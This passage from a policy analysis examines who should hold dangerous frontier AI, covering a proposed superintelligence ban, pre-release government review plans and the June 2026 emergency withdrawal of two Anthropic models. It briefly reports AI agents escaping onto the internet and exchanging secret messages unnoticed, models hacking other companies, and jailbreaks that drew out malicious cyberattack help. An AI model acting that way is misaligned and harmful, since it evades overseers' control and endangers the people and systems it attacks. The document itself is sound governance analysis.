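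Ackerman also misreads a draft bill that Anthropic supports as permission for a model to kill or seriously injure up to 50 people, because regulators could block a release only above that number. A threshold for blocking a release does not by itself excuse smaller harms, any more than a speed limit excuses careless driving below it. The complaint has some force as a question about who sets the number, since Anthropic helped draft a rule it would have to obey.

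### Property and arbitrary power

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, made the most influential case against the department in Hyperdimensional's *Clawed*. He concedes that it does not sound right for a private company to limit what the military does with technology, and that Anthropic's terms were closer to policy than to the usual technical conditions. A manufacturer that certifies a jet only up to a certain altitude is not forbidding the air force to fly higher. But military contracts routinely restrict use, sometimes by country, and two administrations had accepted Anthropic's terms.

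Ball argues that a government that changes its mind about a contract's terms is entitled to cancel the contract, advise its contractors to refuse such terms, or write a procurement rule against them. But if it tries to ruin the seller instead, every company learns that it must accept the state's terms or lose its business, and private property means little. Ball also expects customers and investors to come to regard American AI as politically risky, capital to cost more, and foreign governments to look for alternatives.

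This is a strong objection to arbitrary coercion, but it doesn't apply to a general law that Congress passes openly. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the US government ownership of all fissionable material in the country without ending private property. Ball agrees that passing a law is the proper way to make new policy, but thinks American legislators have become so slow that everyone now uses other means, including Anthropic, which used a contract, and the department, which used a threat. If Ball is right about Congress, public control through legislation may not be available, and the choice is between a company's limits and the executive branch's discretion. Ball warns readers not to assume that "democratic" control and government control are the same.

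Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, objects to state control even when it is lawful. He starts from the premise that technology advances when many firms try different things and some fail. He argues that public owners and licensing boards replace that process with official judgement and eventually protect the companies they supervise. His main example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set US airline routes and fares. President Carter appointed the economist Alfred Kahn to reform it, and Kahn concluded that the only solution was to abolish it. In a more recent, political example, the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

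The airline case shows that regulators can make a consumer market stagnate, but it counts for less when a capability helps people attack power grids, because slower spread may be what the regulator wants. Thierer's history is also selective, since Defense Department money built the ARPANET, from which the internet grew. Thousands of competing entrepreneurs is also not an accurate description of the frontier, where Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, named just two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, as racing each other to superintelligence.

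Thierer's worry about speech is harder to answer. The model that finds flaws in software also answers questions about elections and wars, so a government that takes control of it because it can find software flaws also gains influence over those answers. R Street notes that the head of the US broadcasting regulator has already threatened stations' licences over their coverage of the Iran war. A law would help if it let officials restrict access to hacking functions but forbade them to interfere with the model's answers about politics, though someone would have to check that they obeyed.

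### Whether winning an election is enough

Thompson, Smith and Luckey all rely on the fact that voters choose the president but not Amodei. Bovens's definition of accountability and the five questions drawn from it show how much that fact settles.

An election makes clear who decides but supplies no law to judge the decision by. The department wanted contracts that allowed "all lawful use", which would have left existing statutes as the only limits, and legislators wrote most of those before machines could search a whole population's records. Voters also cannot punish an operation they never hear of. If they do hear of it, they may have to wait up to four years to reverse it, and they cannot vote out a second-term president who is barred from standing again. Congress can remove a president sooner, but only if two thirds of the senators present vote to convict.

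A company that follows only its own policy does no better. Its chief executive decides, under rules the company can rewrite, and the company tells the public only what it chooses to. Customers can leave, which is some check, but most of the people a misused model would harm are not customers. So elected and unelected holders do differ, but on only one of the five questions. A state holder bound by a specific statute, with judges and cleared legislators who can see what it does, would do better than either. That is a reason to build the checks before transferring the power, because afterwards the holder will have more means to resist them.

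The case for state control depends on the particular government. The monopoly-on-force argument is fairly persuasive in a country where courts can stop the executive and the executive obeys them. Where courts can't do that, a company with published limits may be the safer holder of some capabilities, even though nobody elected it.

### The case for no holder

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want nobody to have the most dangerous systems. In a 3 September statement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, they argue that company leaders admit they do not fully understand the technology and are losing control of it. They say a system more capable than people could act against them, and neither a company nor a government could then stop it, so no one should build one. They cite a July incident in which more than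 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found their own way onto the internet and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The incident is good evidence that present controls fail, but it cannot show that better ones are impossible.

Unlike Smith and Ackerman, who fear whoever controls the machine, the sponsors fear that nobody will control it. If the sponsors are right, there is no point in arguing over who should hold it.

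The sponsors introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It defines superintelligence as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, used a lower threshold of matching human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, which some models arguably already did.

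The bill has three main parts besides the permanent ban:

- *A pause.* Work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations would stop at once. It could resume when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules.
- *Permission.* After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that they would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. A board of scientific and technical advisers would support the department.
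- *Precursor traits.* Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. They include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, get around restrictions to hack computers, help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify its own functions.

Under the bill, individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face dissolution, the "corporate death penalty". Companies could still hold everything short of superintelligence and its precursors, but only under a strict permit system.

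The bill is most open to attack over its precursor list. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) notes that the sponsors have said today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. By their own description, then, leading models already have at least two of the forbidden traits. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* supports the point about research, reporting that AI systems were doing 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI, which is true of small systems, but a firm could be breaking the law just by possessing a current frontier model. The criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, so ignorance of what a model could do might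 not be a defence.

The list also includes models that the argument for the ban doesn't cover. A model that is excellent at hacking and follows instructions is dangerous because of its users. Preventing misuse is a legitimate reason to restrict it, but the claim that no holder could control it doesn't apply.

Even a ban requires someone to handle the forbidden systems. The department would monitor frontier models for dangerous capabilities and supervise the removal of those capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence, so its inspectors would need access to systems that nobody else may have. A related weakness is that the pause ends only when the department has its staff and rules. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty or end it by adopting minimal rules, depending on their view of AI.

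*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that the bill faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. It has not become law and will lapse if it is not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress and hopes for some Republican votes. That bill would target recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. According to Reason, Sanders's September bill uses that term once without defining it, so the narrower bill would first need a definition.

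Critics who share the sponsors' fears have mostly objected to the US acting alone. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports an AI agency and is open to a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country. The bill does direct the US government to seek international agreements, but the president told the United Nations General Assembly that same week that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that he opposed any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

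### Whether a ban makes the state stronger

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue in *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?* that a ban would add very little to the total power of the state, even though it would greatly affect the AI industry. They are responding to people who distrust governments and may suspect that a ban is state control under another name. They point out that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, and that nuclear treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. The treaties they want would also forbid governments to build superintelligence, so officials would not be taking a weapon from companies to keep for themselves.

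Whether a ban on AI capabilities comparable to weapons applies to the government depends on how it is drafted. US courts presume that the word "person" in a statute excludes the federal government unless Congress indicates otherwise, so a ban meant to bind the Pentagon has to name it or define its terms broadly. Otherwise, a law intended to keep everyone from holding these capabilities could leave the federal government as the only holder.

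Yudkowsky and Soares also say that enforcement need not intrude on ordinary life, because building a leading AI takes a very large number of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. That could change if training becomes more efficient. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second completes about 10²¹ in a month, so a training run at the bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations needs roughly 10,000 such chips for a month, which an inspector could find. If the computing needed for the same performance falls threefold each year, the same result would need only about 40 chips after five years, which would fit in a server rack or two and be much harder to find. Nobody knows how much computing a superintelligence would take, so these figures illustrate the trend rather than predict a date.

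*If Anyone Builds It* accepts that serious AI work might be possible on a laptop in ten years if chips and methods keep improving, and proposes stopping that improvement too. This keeps inspections easy but widens the ban from a few large data centres to research on algorithms. Much of that research is people publishing mathematics and code, so Thierer's concern about speech would apply to the ban as well. The claim that a ban adds little state power is strongest if the ban comes soon, most countries with advanced chips join, and slowing hardware progress is enough.

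### Spreading the capability and strengthening defences

Some researchers think the choice of holder gets too much attention. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) set out a position between expecting superintelligence to remake society and defending the status quo. They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they argue that people and organisations change slowly, and that this will limit how fast AI affects society. They therefore urge institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against the risks.

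For weapon-equivalent capabilities, this means getting the tools to defenders and fixing weaknesses in what attackers would target. A water company would use a hacking model to find vulnerabilities in its own systems. Hospitals would keep working copies of their records offline, and public laboratories would get better at detecting unfamiliar diseases. These measures are appealing because they work against attackers who use stolen, foreign or open-weight models, whom no domestic ownership rule can reach.

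The argument from slow adoption is less reassuring when the adopter is a criminal. A hospital may need a year to buy and install new software, while a gang of five needs an afternoon. Kapoor and colleagues also describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. Hacking is easy to verify because a program can check at once whether it has broken in. Growing a virus is slower and messier to check. Their distinction therefore suggests that AI's offensive ability will improve fastest in hacking, where organisations are notoriously slow to install fixes.

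Whether defence can keep up with attack probably depends on the capability. A software company can send a patch to millions of machines in a day, and the surge in reported flaws in spring 2026 shows that defenders can use AI to find many flaws. Biology has no equivalent, because a vaccine takes months to develop and test, and people have to agree to take it. It would therefore be consistent to spread cyber tools widely among defenders while tightly controlling the most dangerous AI help with biology.

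Resilience is also more compatible with the other positions than their advocates imply. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) summarises a strategy from the research organisation RAND that would keep several options open because nobody knows how the next few years will go. The US government would invest in citizens' and firms' capacity to respond, prepare plans for a crisis, build expertise in regulating AI, and develop ways to verify any future agreement. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has an interest in the outcome, but nearly all of these steps would be useful whether a company, the state or no one ends up holding the models, and a legislature can take them before deciding who should.

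### How the number of holders changes the answer

Every position depends on an assumption about how many organisations can build or run a dangerous model. The number matters because each additional holder adds to the risk of theft. If each holder independently had a 2% chance each year of having its model's weights stolen, the yearly chance of at least one theft would be 2% with one holder, about 4% with two, 18% with ten and 64% with 50.

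Reducing 50 possible holders to a few would prevent many thefts, whoever those few are. Merging two holders into a state programme would lower the risk by two percentage points and leave no rival to expose or counter an abuse. The true figures are unknown, and holders who rely on the same safeguards may all fail together. But the calculation suggests that when only two companies lead, the case for a single public holder is weaker than it first appears, and weaker still if a state programme attracts more determined spies than a company does.

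All of this depends on the holders being able to keep others out. Uren reads a warning from five national cyber agencies as meaning that nobody can keep advanced hacking ability from malicious users any longer. If that is right, it undermines the case for exclusive state control of that ability as well as the case for a ban. Limiting access to a small group of holders might still be possible for biological capabilities and the most capable future systems, if governments act before anyone publishes the weights of comparable models.

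### What the public prefers

Survey evidence on who should be in charge is thin. Wiblin cites a YouGov/Economist poll from the time of the Anthropic dispute, in which nearly twice as many Americans favoured letting the companies set limits as thought the military should be free to use AI tools as it liked. Wiblin gives neither the exact wording nor the sample size. YouGov/Economist polls usually question about 1,500 adults, and a gap that large in such a sample is unlikely to be chance unless most people had no opinion.

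The poll result counts against the claim that Anthropic defied the will of the people, but it is much weaker evidence that people want companies to hold dangerous capabilities. As Wiblin describes it, the poll offered a choice between limits set by companies and no limits, so a respondent who wanted Congress to write the limits would have had to pick the companies or decline to choose. Party loyalty may also have shaped the answers, since Noahpinion observed that liberals tended to side with Anthropic and conservatives with the department. A more useful survey would offer Congress, a regulator, the military, the companies and a ban as separate answers. It would also ask about ownership, release and military use in separate questions, because someone could easily want a private owner, a public regulator with a veto on release, and legal limits on military use.

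## Reviewing models before release

A state can share authority over a model's release while the company keeps the model and its weights. The company has to show the model to the government, or get the government's permission, before customers can use it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reports that Amodei compares this with the testing of cars, airplanes and drugs. But drugs and cars are regulated differently in the United States. A drug company needs approval before it sells a drug, whereas a carmaker certifies its own cars, and the regulator tests some of them later and can order a recall. Some American proposals would give the government less power over AI than it has over either drugs or cars.

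### The steps of a review

A full review has six steps:

1. *Notice.* The developer tells the reviewer that a model is coming. The rules define which models count and how early the notice must arrive.
2. *Access.* The reviewer's staff use the model, usually on the company's own servers, so custody does not change. They need a version with the safeguards off as well as the version customers will get, because a model that refuses every dangerous request reveals little about what it could do after a jailbreak.
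3. *Testing.* The staff measure the model's uplift and how well the safeguards hold.
4. *Finding.* They write down their conclusions, and the rules determine who may read them.
5. *Decision.* Somebody releases the model, delays it or changes it first.
6. *Appeal.* A developer that disagrees with the decision asks a court or another independent body to overturn it.

Even a thorough test gives a government no control over a model unless the government can also block its release. Suppose reviewers find that a company's model can shut down a water-treatment plant. If the regulator decides whether the model is released, the model stays on the company's servers until the company fixes the problem. If the company decides, it can release the model anyway, and the finding matters only if customers, insurers or a court act on it.

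A review before release also misses what a company does with a model during development. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic each confirmed in summer 2026 that their models had hacked other companies, which a model can do before it is released.

### The June order and the unpublished framework

Executive Order 14409 makes the whole process optional for the developer. According to the text in the Federal Register, a developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". These are organisations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that the government helps choose and that get a model early to strengthen their defences. Under the order, the 30 days are counted back from the release to these partners, though press reports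 often count them from public release. The version the public gets may therefore differ from the one officials tested.

The order rules out using the framework to create a "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so the developer decides whether to release a model. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" and have no duty to publish them. The order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

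Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) says the administration reportedly considered mandatory reviews and dropped the idea. A draft in May allowed up to 90 days for a review, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm. The 30 days in the order looks more like a compromise than an estimate of how long the tests take. It may be enough to test hacking, since the attack on HAWK took 60 hours. It is too short for a laboratory trial like Active Site's, which gave novices eight weeks, so a 30-day review that covered biology would have to rely on quicker, less realistic tests.

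The agencies had until 1 August to turn the order into a working framework. On 3 August the White House said they had met the deadline but would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). The next day officials went through it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and others. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies will get the details, and that nobody outside knows whether allied governments can be trusted partners. The framework was still secret on 10 September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026)).

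The government has good reasons to hide the test questions, but not the review procedure. An attacker learns nothing useful from knowing how long a review lasts, who signs the finding or how the government protects a company's secrets, and a small developer cannot prepare for rules it has never read. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and the right wants the framework published, and that open-source developers were mostly absent from the preview. Their absence matters for safety as well as competition, because a review before release is the only chance to stop a dangerous open-weight model. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Forlini, objected to regulating such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules". The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* says that,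 judging by leaks, the framework omits many of the main concerns about AI safety.

In practice the review is less voluntary than the order suggests. In June the government used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market. It then worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says officials delayed that model before approving it. Later that month Google gave the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber. A developer that declines a review must therefore consider what else officials might do. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline, and suggests that Congress look at how the Anthropic episode affects compliance. The large companies will probably keep taking part. But if they do so because of pressure, the government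 has something close to a veto, without the published standard, written finding or appeal that a licensing law would normally include.

### OpenAI's plan

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the day of the order, proposes making the evaluation compulsory and assigning it to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's centre for testing advanced AI. The government founded CAISI as the AI Safety Institute and by autumn 2026 had renamed it a second time, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Congress would first give CAISI a permanent legal basis, more money, faster hiring and access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough expertise, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release.

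CAISI would test a model's abilities, its safeguards and the risk that remains when the safeguards work. It could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings with its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by statute, even for lack of staff or machines, the developer could release the model without penalty.

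The deadline protects companies from an agency that delays a model for months by doing nothing. It also means that Congress could effectively cancel the requirement by underfunding CAISI, without voting to repeal it. In the same plan, OpenAI wants federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation. This would offset the problem a little, because developers that sell to the government would have a reason to want the review finished, though other developers would not.

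Public findings could also restrain a company that the government cannot legally stop from releasing a model. Releasing a model a week after a federal laboratory has described it as dangerous would embarrass the company in front of investors and strengthen the case of anyone who later sues. The strength of this restraint depends on how much of the findings the company may redact and on whether courts hold developers liable for severe harm. OpenAI supports liability in principle but proposes no standard for it.

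### What would have to exist first

Writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Khan (2026) marks up OpenAI's plan in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* and asks what it would take to make each provision work. Khan's main complaint is that OpenAI presents the duties as a list when they are really a sequence, and that the early steps do not exist.

OpenAI's plan never defines "severe risk", although its provisions on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term. Its term "critical safety incident" reminds Khan of a 2022 law that requires companies to report serious cyber incidents, because four years later officials still haven't settled which incidents companies must report. Blueprints often leave definitions to the people who draft the statute, though, and Congress could borrow some from California's SB 53.

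The lack of test methods is a bigger problem, because legislation cannot create them. Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control, two of the risks that matter most to the plan. Even the methods for chemical, biological and cyber risks are unsettled. Events since June support this. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, announced that on 24 November the government asked for public comment on a draft about measuring uplift. "SI", short for super intelligence, is the administration's term for AI. If compulsory evaluations began now, they would rely on methods that are still in draft.

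In Khan's view, the sequence matters most with preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. OpenAI wants Congress to build on the laws of California, New York and Illinois and then preempt state rules on the same risks. Congress can preempt a state law in a day, but building a testing agency takes years. If preemption came first, developers could escape SB 53, which is already in force, before the federal replacement worked. OpenAI does say that preemption should come with the federal framework "in place", but that could mean either enacted or operating. Congress could remove the ambiguity by keeping state laws in force until CAISI had, for example, completed every required review on time for a year. Anthropic, which is stricter than OpenAI on preemption, opposes it unless the federal regime is at least as strong as its own proposals, and even then would leave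 people free to sue under state law.

### Anthropic's plan

Anthropic's framework starts from documents. A developer would test its own models, publish a system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) with each significant release, and publish an overall risk report every six months. An outside evaluator with no financial interest in the developer would see the uncensored reports, use the most capable models and publish its own opinion. A government agency would then look for four kinds of violation:

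- The developer has not completed and published the required documents or evaluations.
- The evaluator is not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found that the models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe even with their safeguards.

The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the violation, or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Anthropic presents these powers as options and says a legislature could start with something lighter.

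Anthropic also lists ways to keep the agency from abusing its powers. The agency might have to sue and persuade a judge, though in an emergency it could take temporary measures that would expire if the court did not uphold them. It could act only on the four violations, a limit Anthropic calls "cabined discretion". It would also have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could challenge its remedies in a fast-tracked court case. After the Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic in the spring, it is easy to see why the company wants these limits, which would also protect its competitors.

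The framework does not make a developer wait for a finding before first releasing a model, so it resembles the rules for cars more than those for aircraft, although Khan describes it as a testing regime like the Federal Aviation Administration's. The system card comes out when the model does, and the evaluator reviews the latest risk report, which may be months old. The agency can restrict the current model and keep the *next* one off the market. An evaluator might catch a dangerous model before release, while the company is using it internally, because the risk reports also cover internal use. To guarantee a check before release, a legislator would have to add a waiting period.

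Limiting the agency's discretion also has a drawback. If an outside evaluator cleared a model but the agency's own specialists concluded that it was dangerous, using classified information about a hostile state's plans, the agency could not act on their conclusion. Government's access to information that private evaluators lack is one of the better arguments for involving it at all. Anthropic says a government body might eventually take over the evaluator's job, but then the same government would make the finding and bring the case, and the judge would be the main protection left.

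| Step | June order | OpenAI's plan | Anthropic's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Developer may ask whether a model is covered | Compulsory for the most capable models once CAISI is ready | System card at release, risk report every six months |
| Access | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Before public release, for a period set by statute | Outside evaluator uses the most capable models |
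| Testing | Government, on hacking | CAISI, on several severe risks | Developer and evaluator, on four risks |
| Finding | Shared "as appropriate" | Developer publishes it with a response | Evaluator publishes its own review |
| Decision | Developer | Developer, even if CAISI is late | Developer, but the agency can seek penalties, bans or limits |
| Appeal | No new right | None described | Court approval or fast judicial review |

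### The Great American AI Act

In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would create a federal framework and temporarily preempt certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Transformer reports that the draft would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and that CAISI would license private organisations to audit models. Frontier developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but could ignore the auditor's recommendations. The draft would also authorise $100 million for CAISI.

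The draft's sponsors, like OpenAI, are reluctant to let anyone block a release, and like Anthropic, they rely on private auditors. In July Transformer reported that they had not introduced the draft and that its preemption clause was too broad for most Democrats, leaving it almost no chance of passing in this Congress. They have tried to pass parts of it separately. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee had approved Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write CAISI into law. The bill would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules allowed, and order a study of whether it needs more powers. It would make CAISI harder to abolish but would not require developers to submit models.

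### How much reviewing the government can do

All of these plans need people to do the testing. Suppose five developers each release six models or major updates a year, and each review takes 30 days. That makes 30 reviews and 900 days of reviewing a year, so an average of about 2.5 reviews would be under way at any time.

That fits Khan's suggestion that, with only about five leading laboratories, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. It sounds manageable, but developers do not space their releases evenly. If models arrived at random and each review had to start at once to finish before the deadline, a centre with three review teams would have no team free for about 28% of models. Under OpenAI's plan, roughly eight of the 30 models would be released without a completed review. With five teams, the number would fall to about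 two. The real figures would probably be worse, because rivals tend to answer each other's releases within weeks.

CAISI would struggle to pay for this. Transformer puts CAISI's funding this year at about $15 million, including $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year loan. Spread over 30 reviews, that is $500,000 each, with nothing left for research, standards or testing foreign models. The HAWK attack used about $100,000 of computing, so five searches of that kind would use up the budget for one review. Developers could provide the computing free, but CAISI would then depend on their generosity to search more thoroughly. The $100 million in the draft Great American AI Act would come to about $3.3 million per review.

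Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, by Transformer's count. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the funding ratio at eight to one because it counts only CAISI's regular $10 million. Talent is less of a problem for CAISI than money. Transformer says it has some of the best technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI. In May, CAISI added agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. But nobody in government or industry has a legal duty to act on what CAISI finds.

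### What voluntary promises have achieved

The United States has tried relying on promises before. In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including to test models before release and protect their weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on their public disclosures about keeping these commitments. The average score was 52% overall and 17% on securing model weights, where most of the companies scored zero.

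The study measured disclosure, so a company that protected its weights very well but told nobody would also have scored zero. Companies have more reason to say little about security than about other areas. Still, the low score means that outsiders could not tell the careful companies from the careless ones, so the companies' security promises gave the public little protection.

On 29 September 2026, the president and the heads of several companies signed a pledge at the White House, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI as the signatories (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Each company promised robust internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether they work, and a board committee to evaluate the reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump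 says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The president called the pledge "morally binding". It is not legally enforceable, though it leaves open later legislation (Hürriyet Daily News, *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*).

The auditor is an improvement on 2023 because someone outside the company would look at the evidence. But the auditor reports to the company's own board, and by early November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. The company may also choose its auditor. The day before the signing, the Federation of American Scientists complained in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims about AI still rested entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors they had selected. One remedy, suggested in Anthropic's framework for high-stakes cases, is to assign highly rated evaluators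 at random.

The next stage may give the industry a larger role. The White House has set up a "Super Intelligence Force" to put the pledge into practice. Under its plan, the director of national intelligence may let industry leaders form a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). American stockbrokers have such a body, but a federal regulator supervises it and approves most of its rules. Without similar supervision, AI companies would be judging one another.

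### Signs that a review is failing

Missed deadlines are the easiest failure to detect. An auditor can use the dates of findings and releases to count the models released before their findings were issued. One or two such cases a year might be bad luck. A rising share means that the reviewer is too small or that developers are sending models too late, and the auditor could tell which from the dates when developers gave notice.

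A reviewer that stops publishing is harder to judge, because outsiders cannot tell whether it found nothing, found something too dangerous to describe or had orders to keep quiet. In June officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the president's order, as Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. Congress began asking about the pause in August, and the reports had still not resumed in November. Transformer noticed that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found and none from CAISI. A reviewer with secrets to protect could at least publish which models it tested, when it tested them and whether the developer changed anything as a result.

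Developers can also gain too much influence over the tests. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would work with them to develop measures of recursive self-improvement. Khan warns that a body that keeps revising its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party involved. Some cooperation is unavoidable, since the companies know their models best. The warning signs are a test that changes shortly after a company's model fails it, and a set of tests that the companies have seen in full. Public comment on draft methods, like NIST's in November, helps with the first problem, and keeping some test questions secret helps with the second.

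Finally, decision-makers may ignore the testers' findings. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the June action against them, but the outcome depended on a contest for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. The White House removed one director after four days in April, and the successor resigned within months. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information. Supporters of closer ties told the Associated Press that such ties could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money, while critics feared that officials would soften its findings to please the industry. Both effects are possible.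 If CAISI published its findings before the White House made its decision, outsiders could at least see when the decision differed from the findings.

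## Ordering a model withdrawn in an emergency

A review before release cannot catch everything, so a government may need to withdraw a model that people are already using. The US government first did this on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had launched them three days earlier and could comply only by switching both off for everyone. The order worked within hours, but the department issued it without stating reasons, and no court ruled on its legality.

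### From launch to return

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went on general sale on 9 June with filters meant to stop it from helping hackers. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend important software. A person close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and that officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

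The first report of a jailbreak came on launch day from Xander Davies of Britain's AI Security Institute, who wrote that testers had needed only a few hours to get malicious answers to single questions. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported that after two more days the testers could sometimes get the model to take several malicious steps in a row. But it was Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing, that raised the alarm in Washington. Amazon's researchers had used a series of prompts to get restricted information about cyberattacks, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials on Thursday 11 June. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

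An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A person at Anthropic described a 1 pm call that gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models but no details of the threat. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm, and users lost access by about 10 pm.

In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, including those on its own staff. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, set no end date and gave no reason, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and many of them used the models through other companies' software, so Anthropic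 could not easily identify them.

Anthropic's engineers met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 remained unavailable (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). He lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

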